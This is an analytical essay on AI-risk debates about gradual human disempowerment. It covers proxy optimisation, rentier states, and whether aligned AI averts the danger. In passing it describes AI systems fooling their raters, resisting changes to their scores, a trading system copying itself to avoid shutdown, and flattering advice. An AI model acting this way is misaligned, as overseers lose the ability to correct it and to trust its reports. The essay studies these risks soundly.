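People have used powerful optimisers before and have usually corrected them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post from December 2019, gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve many kinds of optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

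Dantzig could see what was wrong with the menu before eating it, and no rival was benefiting from following it. A future regulator might lack both advantages. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the pressure to keep a bad proxy would be so strong. He notes that governments regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms, and that the biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, which shield them from some of that pressure. In his view, voters follow legislation so little that politicians are hardly under pressure to optimise every law for re-election. Ngo also expects millions of systems with different goals to mostly cancel each other out. That seems too optimistic, because a police system and an investment adviser may have no goal in common, yet each would score better if people overlooked its failures.

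*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why correction might come too late. Anyone who gives up a useful system while others keep using it falls behind. People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. It is hard to argue that things are going badly when every measurable indicator is rising. Society comes to depend on the systems, and once medical and law schools have closed, few people have the skills to replace the systems. Finally, the systems may resist changes that would lower their scores.

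Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British benefited them at first, and a tribe that refused to exchange land for guns risked devastation by tribes that had accepted. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1872, after broken agreements, confiscations and wars, the British had substantial control over the country's future. The case shows how decisions that make sense for each group can add up to a lasting loss of influence for all of them. But the British were a rival people with their own aims, so the case is at least as good a parallel for AI takeover as for AI systems pursuing a bad proxy.

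CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is closer to Christiano's first scenario. Its figures influenced officers' pay and promotion, and officers responded by under-reporting crime. According to Clarke, New York's reported crime rate was down by 80% in one year, while officers put the real fall at about 40%. If both figures are right, the share of crimes recorded had fallen by two-thirds. The manipulation eventually came to light, and crime had still gone down, though Clarke thinks the pressure to meet targets may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

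A bad proxy can also be better than the alternative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Clarke that people might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted this but warned that each such choice could entrench the algorithm or set a precedent for more powerful ones. It is also unclear how bad it would be if a bad proxy became permanent. Clarke's list of possibilities ranges from slow extinction to a world that is better than today's but uses only a small part of the resources humanity could have reached. People living through these outcomes could recognise only some of them as disasters.

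### Does better AI make the gap easier to see?

Ngo argues that AI should also improve measurement. Google's search engine optimises mainly for things that are easy to measure, yet it has given people much better access to information. An automated economy might also produce better records than today's economy, where much is invisible to central planners. Christiano replies that such benefits don't determine what shapes the long-run future. Until now, only human reasoning has shaped it. Once other kinds of reasoning do too, its direction may change, even if people reason better than they used to.

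Ngo then distinguished the feedback used to train a system, which must be easy to collect, from the checks developers can run once it is in use, which can take far more effort, including years of work by thousands of researchers. A system trained only on the first kind has had no practice at fooling the second. Christiano expects developers to keep whichever training methods do well on the later checks, which turns those checks into targets too. Training that works on tasks lasting from one second to one month also already covers six orders of magnitude, so extending it to two years, only about one more, may be a short step. By contrast, waiting longer isn't enough to test whether a system does what people ultimately want, because nobody can define that cleanly.

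Additional checks also help less if the checkers share the weaknesses of the systems they check. Gradient Institute, a research organisation that studies AI safety, warns that a single unusual prompt or situation can make a whole group of similar AI agents fail at the same time. Their shared failure looks like agreement to a human overseer. Many systems now in use rely on one language model to judge another's output, so the problem affects a common safeguard. Measurement could therefore fail even if no system tries to deceive anyone, a possibility that Christiano's story of captured cameras leaves out.

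### Does the scenario need agents after all?

Ngo at first thought Christiano's slow scenario was about narrow tools, and found it implausible. A police system that hid its failures from surveys and journalists for years would have to understand people, plan ahead and overcome opposition. That would make it an agent with the wrong goals, which is the familiar worry about misaligned AI. A system that capable should also be easier to train on a vague goal such as keeping people safe.

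Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow tools, and that the systems in both halves of his essay understand the world well. People, not the systems, proceed by trial and error, because they can't see how the systems reason and have to choose between them by results. Ngo accepted the correction and no longer fully endorsed the objection. In a comment on Clarke's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave an economic reason to expect agents: anyone who wants money or power gains a great deal from systems that can plan over long periods.

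Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what a system learns when people reward it for following instructions. It might learn to do what they ask, or to do whatever they would rate highly. The two lead to similar behaviour until the system becomes good at fooling people. Ngo expected the first, because early in training a system learns a lot about its instructions and very little about the rating process. Christiano thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them. He put the chance of getting a helpful motivation, if developers really tried, at about 25% to 75%.

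This exchange predates today's AI assistants. Ngo's example of a plausible training method was to give a large language model written instructions and reward it when a person thought it had succeeded. Developers adopted that method widely, and it produced general systems that take instructions, as Ngo had predicted, rather than a separate optimiser for each statistic. These systems now also carry out long tasks as agents, so doubts about what narrow tools could do matter much less than they did. But rewarding a model for seeming to succeed could teach it either of the lessons that Ngo and Christiano were arguing about, so the method's success does not show which one the systems have learnt.

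Developers have since added much more training on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and models have improved especially fast there, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about measurable goals. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a policy made a society better over twenty years. If agents that pursue good ratings run such policies, the resulting harm would be a form of misalignment even if none of them sought power. Better alignment methods would be the most direct remedy.

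## What happens to economies, states and cultures that no longer need people?

Even a well-aligned AI system works for some company or government, so its effects depend partly on that institution's incentives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have because none of them could run without people. Dafoe suggested something similar about the industrial era. Companies needed workers and customers to grow, and governments had to keep their populations alive, reasonably healthy and fairly cooperative to raise revenue and armies. If machines can do the work, institutions lose this reason to treat people well.

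### The argument in six steps

The case consists of six claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. Economies, states and cultures shape the future, and at present they give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep these institutions in line. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and shopping, and the institutions also depend on human work and thought.
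3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
6. If the failures go far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

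The claim about harmful rewards is close to Christiano's worry about measurable proxies. Most of the argument's originality is in a different claim, that institutions serve people because they depend on people.

The six claims also depend on AI becoming able to do nearly everything people do, at lower cost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of these accounts. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed a large human workforce, people would keep much of their present influence.

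People steer an institution explicitly when they act to change what it does, as when they vote out a government or boycott a brand. They can also steer it implicitly, without intending to, because it depends on them to function. A factory that poisons its workers soon has nobody to run it. An official who finds an order outrageous may delay it, leak it or resign, so a plan that takes ten thousand people to carry out has to be tolerable to most of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

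The two kinds of steering overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer can't manage without the strikers. A boycott works only if the company needs the boycotters' money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, people could still strike, but the employer would lose nothing.

Dependence on people has never guaranteed that they are treated well. Plantation owners relied entirely on slaves and gave them no say in anything. But dependence does seem to limit how badly rulers behave. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thinks this holds only while people remain economically indispensable.

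### An economy with fewer workers and customers

Kulveit and colleagues count gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, both by who earns it and by who spends it. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Labour's share indicates how much production depends on human work, and consumers' share indicates how far producers have to please human buyers. Most households pay for their purchases out of wages, so automation that shrinks labour's share also threatens consumers' share, unless people get an income from elsewhere.

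Four pressures push companies to automate, even if their managers would rather not. One is competition, as in Critch's production web. Another is scale. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can make as many copies of a trained AI system as it can pay to run, and the copies work day and night. The law also favours machines, since employing a person brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Finally, the belief that human skills will soon lose their value can be self-fulfilling. If students and employers hold it, they will invest less in those skills, and people will then compare even worse with machines.

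Governments could fairly easily remove AI's legal advantage over human workers by taxing automated work as heavily as wages. That would slow automation, but it wouldn't make human experts any quicker to train, and a tax high enough to offset every advantage of AI would leave a country's firms less competitive than foreign rivals.

People may lose influence over their work before they lose the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose an assistant nudges a team of journalists towards stories they would not have chosen on their own, and the team still produces more than newsrooms without AI. Journalism would then drift away from the journalists' values, even though every article still had a human byline.

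In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the economic loss may at first be only relative. Suppose GDP grows fivefold and consumer spending only doubles. Consumers can buy twice as much, but their share of all spending falls from 70% to 28%, so producers have less reason to care what consumers want.

Relative loss can become absolute loss when the supply of a good is roughly fixed. If a household's income doubles while the price of land rises fivefold, the household can afford only 40% as much land as before. Energy and minerals could become scarce for people in the same way if data centres and robot factories bid for them.

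But something other than people would have to do the spending, and the economic argument is missing an account of how it would get the money. Davidson asks why AI systems would come to own anything. If they don't, the profits still go to human owners, though there may be few of them. Davidson thinks the argument could work if the law lets AI systems earn and keep money, or if AI systems that buy and build things on people's behalf represent them badly. A commenter suggests that automated companies could also blur the line between investing and consuming, since a new data centre counts as investment whether or not any person ever benefits from it. Davidson accepts that this blurring could tip an economy towards the preferences of AI systems.

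### A state that can do without its citizens

In most rich countries, workers and consumers pay most of the tax, so a government that lets its population become sick or idle loses revenue. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, the government would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens. In the summary on their website, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

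Rulers also need people to enforce their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Soldiers and police may hesitate to attack a crowd that includes their relatives, but automated forces would have no such ties. A government that could watch, predict and suppress protest without human help would have much less to fear from an angry population.

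Courts and legislatures depend on human understanding as well as human labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what existing law requires. Statutes could grow so long and intricate that citizens would need another AI system's help to challenge an official decision. Davidson, who favours handing decisions to well-aligned AI, thinks that an AI representing each person's political interests could fix many oversight problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the danger that people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. Elections would still take place and ministers would still sign documents, but neither would have much effect on what the state did.

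### Oil states as a test case

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a precedent for what AI revenue might do. These states live largely on payments for a natural resource, usually oil, so their income hardly depends on their citizens' work. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who noticed that a government able to fund itself without taxing its citizens was freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing a slogan of the American Revolution.

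The best support comes from countries whose oil production fell. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries that passed a production peak between 1960 and 2019 and then had at least ten years of decline. It scores democracy from 0 to 1, based on fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. Before the peak, the countries' scores moved in line with the average trend in the sample. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points higher relative to that trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, by which time most exporting governments had seized control of their oil income.

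Other changes fit the idea that a government needs its citizens more when it has less money of its own. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of GDP after a decade. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while state violence stayed the same at first and fell sharply only after about ten years. Andersen and colleagues explain that oil money had let rulers dampen demands for democracy with low taxes and high spending, and buy the loyalty of the armed forces. They are cautious about causes because other events could have coincided with the peaks. Years later, the oil producers were still much less democratic than other countries.

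Many political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy in general. Smith and Waldner argue that any such effect exists almost entirely in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they find no evidence of it once they correct for survivorship bias, the distortion from studying only the cases that lasted. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, Indonesia and Mexico democratised while they were major producers, and oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson report that researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, but find substantial evidence for the narrower claim that large oil wealth helps authoritarian governments stay in power.

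The evidence is much less alarming for countries that are already democracies. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* describes the effect of oil on them as ambiguous. Guyana was a democracy when it discovered offshore oil. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* describes its democracy as under serious threat, but attributes this to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and politicians' weak commitment to democratic norms. It finds little evidence that oil has made a coup or civil conflict more likely.

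Results also depend on the type of oil and on the institutions that receive the money. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, a study co-written by Marcus Kurtz, links only "easy oil", which is cheap to extract and very profitable, with damage to democracy. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from concentrated resources weakens a government's capacity to raise taxes, except where institutions constrain the executive. AI revenue would resemble easy oil if a few companies made enormous profits that a government could easily tax, and less so if competition kept profits thin and spread them over many firms.

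Research on taxpayers suggests why the source of a government's money matters. In an experiment described in *Accountability and taxation*, participants demanded more accountability over tax revenue than over windfalls when they had earned the taxed money and held it first. Most citizens would have neither earned nor held the money raised by a tax on AI profits. Real taxes may work similarly. A 2017 US law capped federal deductions for state and local taxes at $10,000, which made people more aware of those taxes. *Higher tax burden, less corruption* (2026), a summary of research at Washington State University, reports that a more noticeable tax burden was associated with less political corruption.

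Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live comfortably by world standards but have little say in government. The Gulf monarchies are therefore a better precedent for relative disempowerment than for destitution. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI systems, is wrong about these two countries when it asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their states have no incentive to look after them.

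Oil replaces only tax revenue, though. Every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers, judges and engineers, even if it recruits many of them abroad. No oil state shows how a government would behave if it didn't need people at all, so the oil evidence may understate the danger from AI as easily as overstate it.

### Cultures that no longer depend on human hosts

Until recently, every belief, custom and story needed human minds to survive. Printing presses and television spread ideas more widely, but people still had to think of them and adopt them. This limited how much a successful idea could harm its followers. A belief that stopped them from farming, or kept leading them into hopeless wars, tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade sex, had thousands of members in the United States in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

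Culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but this limit was loose. Footbinding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without ruining the society that practised it. Still, ideas that destroyed most of their followers rarely lasted. Davidson, who rejects much of the paper, accepts that the limit existed and that automation would remove it.

AI systems can now write, compose, argue and keep people company. As they also begin to learn from one another's output, ideas could circulate among them with little human involvement. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but these deaths don't slow its spread, because dogs, bats and other animals carry the virus. Similarly, an ideology that AI systems produced and carried could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster, which would leave people less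 time to find out which new ideas are harmful.

The scenario differs from ordinary cultural change mainly in that new values would no longer have to work for people. Past generations would have disliked many of the values that replaced theirs, but those values still had to work tolerably well for the people who held them.

### Do buyers shape culture, or does culture shape buyers?

Davidson replies that people would keep control of culture as customers. AI systems may supply nearly all films, news and companionship, but if people have most of the money, suppliers will make what people want. Some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as some social media already does. But the victims will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, and others will copy the people who do well by choosing things that help them flourish. An ideology that favours human death would also have to overcome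 strong instincts and people's great wealth. Davidson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and grants that it fails if people lose their economic power first.

Kulveit answered in the comments that this takes too economic a view. Economists usually treat customers' preferences as given, but culture largely forms them, so anyone who produces the overwhelming majority of a society's culture can shape what its members want to buy. His example was political discussion on Twitter, where people in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing Americans. The account owners have almost no economic power, but Kulveit thinks they affect the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

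Davidson found the point interesting but noted that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and would therefore still control what shapes their preferences. Another commenter doubted that ownership would help much, since people already produce clickbait for money. A future clickbait company might have thousands of shareholders who never see its output and want only a return. Their claim on the profits would give them no reason to ask what the product does to its audience.

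The commenters also discussed how European kings lost their power. Most of the best writers were commoners, and the aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that the people should have more say. If AI systems become the best writers, they might similarly persuade people to hand over power. But one commenter pointed out that the French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because hardly anyone else was as witty. AI would make wit plentiful, so even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, they might still make material about as engaging as everyone else's. People could then choose the version they preferred, provided they came across it, which depends on who runs the systems that select what they see.

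Kulveit is surely right that culture shapes preferences, but this doesn't show that preferences will move in a harmful direction. Davidson's check seems likely to work when an idea quickly and visibly hurts the people who adopt it, but much less likely to work when the harm is slow or everyone shares it. A person who comes to believe that AI systems should run everything doesn't become poorer or less popular as a result, and may well get ahead by delegating more than others do. One of Davidson's critics considers this the most worrying version of the scenario, more worrying than a failure to provide people with an income. Customer choice offers little protection against a belief that benefits each person who holds it but weakens people as a group.

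### How a repair to one system burdens another

Companies pay for lobbying and advertising, governments regulate companies and run schools, and culture influences what voters will tolerate and what customers will buy. These links often help people, because a healthy institution can correct a failing one. If wages collapse, for example, voters can demand that the government share out the gains from AI. But companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to push laws and public opinion the other way, and Kulveit and colleagues expect each success to bring them more money to do so.

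Even a successful fix can create a new weakness. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of redistribution, which makes up for lost wages but leaves people dependent on the state. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. AI takes over the job, so the government taxes AI companies and pays the clerk $40,000 a year. The clerk has as much to spend as before, but no employer needs the clerk's work anymore. The treasury used to collect $10,000 a year from the clerk and would now save $40,000 a year by stopping the payments. The clerk's income depends on votes, laws and public sympathy, while AI is also making the government less dependent on its citizens.

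Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does already, given that all property depends on the state to enforce it. A commenter replied that people who can work have something to fall back on. Someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggested that the government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't rely on a new vote for redistribution every year. This would be an improvement on annual payments, because governments usually find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit, but people would still rely on courts and police that no longer needed them.

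Culture is the next safeguard, since a government is less likely to confiscate people's investments if nearly everyone would consider it an outrage. But if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, public opinion may not be a reliable defence either. Each safeguard therefore depends on another institution that is under similar pressure. Chin and colleagues note that humanity has no central authority, and that its resilience has come from having many parts that fail for different reasons. AI could cause the economy, the state and culture to fail for the same reason at about the same time.

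Mutual influence could also keep things going well. Davidson found it unclear why an economy, a state and a culture that start out serving people wouldn't help one another keep doing so. Prosperous citizens can pay for honest media and campaign for good laws, which protect their prosperity. One of his critics agreed that economic and cultural power are tightly linked, but thought that both could easily go wrong together. The links can reinforce either outcome. They make a decline faster and harder to stop, but something else has to start it.

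### Which step carries the most weight?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose their deliberate influence once institutions stop needing their work. If machines do everything, people lose their implicit influence almost by definition. That doesn't settle whether votes, laws and property rights could survive without it, and if they could, the paper's conclusion doesn't follow.

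Pensioners are an encouraging example. Most no longer work, but in rich democracies they receive large payments from the state and have considerable political influence, so it seems a society can look after people whose labour it doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who love them, expect to grow old themselves and staff the offices that send out the payments. A population entirely without work would have no such allies inside its institutions, unless the AI systems there took on that role.

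The evidence from oil-rich democracies is also mixed. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently withstand an influx of oil revenue, which suggests that countries with firm limits on executive power would enter an automated economy in a much better position than countries without them. But the Norwegian state has continued to need its people throughout. The claim that explicit influence depends on implicit influence is therefore plausible, especially for countries that are already authoritarian, but history contains no direct test of it.

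Losing influence would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss were permanent, and that claim needs separate support. In the study of declining oil producers, people regained influence when governments began to run short of oil money and needed taxpayers again. AI labour would not run out as an oil field does, so people would have to regain influence in some other way.

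## Does the danger remain if AI systems do what their operators want?

Once machines do nearly all the work, people control companies and governments only through formal rights such as votes, shares and offices. These rights give their holders a great deal of control if AI systems carry out their wishes, and perhaps very little if they don't. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls gradual disempowerment a useful lens on two known risks rather than an important separate one. He thinks every convincing version either relies on misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people in power. The danger from small groups remains even if AI is obedient, since it could still produce "states unaccountable to their citizenry", as *Extreme power concentration* puts it.

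Davidson addresses misalignment by asking how particular people would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If developers have solved alignment, each of these people can consult a truthful, superintelligent assistant, which would warn them that they were about to lose control. They would want to prevent this, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. They would also interact repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. Davidson suggests that, at worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take whatever the delegates had won.

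### Honest advisers

AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger made related objections in comments on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues after its release in January 2025. Greenblatt expects the people who run organisations to ask AI systems where a proposed change would lead, and to do something else if the answer is that humans would lose all control. Self-interest would be enough, because shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their own power. Greenblatt accepts that many people may be deluded, but thinks that not everyone has to listen, because some would keep their power and could use the courts against organisations that had gone astray.

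Roger expects three conditions to hold, though not with great confidence. The first is that AI systems are honest enough for their makers to prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. The second is that no powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values. The third is that no government comes to think a war that might destroy humanity is a good idea. While these conditions hold, owners know what their AI systems are doing and can redirect them, and politicians notice terrible results even if they can't follow the process behind them. Roger asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the economy builds gold statues of AI gods.

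One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the three conditions failing completely, and expected the limit on AI rights to weaken first. The author also noted that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do. Roger agreed, but said that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, who are happy to keep buying shares. He also accepted that if one of the conditions failed, the feedback loops the paper describes would make it hard to restore.

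### Whom would the adviser work for?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the AI systems inside an institution will serve the institution, and that the person nominally in charge often serves it more than they control it. He gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these bodies collected, and could spend the money. The authority still works in the king's name, but he no longer has any real say in what it does.

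Kulveit sees two possibilities for a president whose government runs on AI. If the systems serve the state as a whole, the president and other office-holders will end up approving decisions that none of them made. If the systems obey the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why office-holders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, which include protecting its people.

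Greenblatt agrees with Kulveit that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system as closely as possible with, say, a charity's mission statement. But he thinks this is such an obvious way to lose power that people in charge would almost always be too savvy to do it. Kulveit doubts that such leaders have so much freedom even today. He says chief executives and prime ministers gain money and status in exchange for serving the logic of their institutions, mostly without realizing they are making this trade.

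Another commenter objected to the comparison with kings because kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI defied their parliaments and were executed, James II lost his throne, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew this history. The commenter concluded that the AI equivalent would be systems seizing some countries by force while other countries surrendered, which is much closer to AI takeover. The commenter seems right about how kings lost power, but Kulveit needs only the weaker point that someone can keep a title long after losing the control that went with it, and the tax authority example shows that.

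An adviser that belongs to an institution may also be unable to help reform it. Kulveit imagines asking a wise, law-abiding AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI confirms the problem and says the government needs massive reform, but it can't discuss how to bring this about because destabilising the government is illegal and other AI systems are monitoring the conversation. It offers mental health advice instead. Duvenaud argued similarly in the interview with Wiblin that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI that could organise a coup or even an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves.

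As a possible remedy, Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes requiring developers to let third parties fine-tune and align their models. Competing firms could then offer versions that serve different users' interests, without the security risks of publishing the models. This would help a citizen whose only available AI adviser served its developer, but a government could still reserve stronger models for itself.

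The danger can remain if the operators disagree about what they want. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for internal use. Some people want its guiding principles to put world peace first and others want them to favour the national interest, so it receives a muddled mixture, which rival factions keep trying to edit. The AI never disobeys, but it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether a government this divided has an intention for the AI to be aligned with.

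### How much does safety cost?

Greenblatt's objection assumes that aligned AI would be only slightly more expensive, slower to develop or less capable than unaligned AI. Researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax, and David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, expects it to be large. If so, developers might know how to build aligned AI and still not build it, because anyone who did would fall behind. Krueger describes this as "misalignment despite also having a solution to alignment".

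In an exchange with Greenblatt, Krueger used a simple model of two rival teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

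Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive. He also argued that an aligned AI could pursue power for Team B exactly as the other AI does for Team A, and leave B's people to decide how to use that power in the end. The extra instruction would then put Team B at almost no disadvantage. If nobody has solved alignment, Team B does lose time working on it, but perhaps only once. Greenblatt supposes that B's lead, set by chance, is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months. B spends one month on safety work, which has a 50% chance of success. It then finishes first only if its lead was more than a month, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of winning with an aligned system is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six, compared with one in two if alignment had required no extra work.

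That is a heavy loss, but a continuing tax would be worse. A team that loses 5% of its resources once will always have 95% as much as an otherwise identical rival, while a team that grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly will have about 8% as much after 50 years. Greenblatt thinks this is where he and Krueger really disagree, since Krueger seems to expect a tax that never ends.

Krueger argues that it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence that it is aligned, and that such evidence will probably continue to take enormous resources to get. Less careful rivals will release a system as soon as it seems fine. An aligned AI might also tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner may accept. After seven such decisions, the chance that the latest system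 is aligned falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even though every aligned system was honest about the odds.

This is probably the best reply to Davidson's reduction. The harm in Krueger's example comes from misaligned AI, so it fails the alignment test. But a better alignment technique would not be enough to prevent it, because people in the example already have one and competition stops them from using it.

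### When good advice isn't enough

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise, which he calls the "conservation of wisdom". Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists in the world, and Byrnes thinks they would all have advised against price controls, but Chávez either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes also expects religious fundamentalists to avoid any AI known for talking people out of their faith, and other users to choose an AI that flatters them. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raised a related problem, granting that truthful advisers might be enough but asking why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones.

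Davidson conceded some of this. He finds it more plausible that advisers would fail to warn people properly about a future that falls far short of its potential than about one in which everyone dies. The distinction seems right, and it limits what the honest-adviser argument can show. People have strong reasons to seek and heed a warning that their lives are in danger, but they can much more easily ignore a slow loss of influence while they are growing richer.

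Another commenter used Christiano's strategy-stealing argument to claim that people who refuse good advice will lose influence, but those who accept it can still compete with any AI system, so humanity as a whole suffers a one-time loss. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold and then stop shrinking. That would avoid a total loss of control, but anyone who cares about how much of the future goes well would still consider it a disaster.

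Duvenaud doubts that good advice would be enough even if everyone had a fully aligned personal representative and listened to it. He sees the dispute as depending on an empirical question, whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a superhuman diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to be the first to make an irrevocable threat, or the less sophisticated ones might reject every complicated deal for fear of a hidden trap. Krueger adds that even when cooperation would benefit everyone, there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Duvenaud is uncertain, and accepts that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough.

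Duvenaud also imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other people in the city care only about their own growth and security, and become richer because they spend no time on monkeys. The representatives dwindle into a small, fairly powerless group. Companies and the government bid for the forest or tax it until even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and rent then bankrupts them.

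The analogy works because many of the people in the city don't answer to any monkey, and they stand for AI systems that don't answer to any person. If every human worked faithfully for some monkey, the city's wealth would belong to monkeys, though perhaps to very few of them. So the story is a good argument against relying on aligned representatives for some people while other AI systems answer to no one, but a weaker argument against a world in which every system does what its human owner wants.

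### What counts as "aligned"

Kulveit thinks much of the debate would benefit from a clearer definition of "aligned". One definition, close to intent alignment, is that an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and is not egregiously bad at handling conflicts between those wants. Under this definition, he denies that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment rely on misalignment. If "aligned" means doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, he agrees that they do. The table separates four cases.

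| How the AI systems behave | Example | Does the danger remain? |
|---|---|---|
| They seek power | A trading system copies itself to other computers so that nobody can switch it off | Yes, as AI takeover |
| They are flawed but do not seek power | An investment adviser plays down long-term risks because clients dislike hearing about them | Yes, as a slow loss caused by misalignment |
| They are intent-aligned | A ministry's system faithfully carries out instructions that serve the ministry and neglect the public | Disputed |
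| They serve people's considered interests | An adviser warns its users when their own choices would cost them influence they would later want | Much less, if the advisers can reach agreements with one another |

Davidson and Kulveit disagree about more than the definition. Davidson accepted Kulveit's weaker standard for the sake of argument, and replied that if AI systems met it, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than he is about power-seeking AI. He expects the people in charge to use intent-aligned systems to stay in charge, whereas Kulveit expects institutions to carry on without those people.

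A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of the paper suggested aiming for AI that is "corrigible" in a strong sense, meaning that it works as an extension of its user and not as a separate agent. The commenter compared this to having prosthetic legs instead of being carried by someone. Such AI would directly counteract disempowerment by making its user more capable. Greenblatt agreed but noted that the paper's authors would not. The commenter admitted that the idea is still conceptual.

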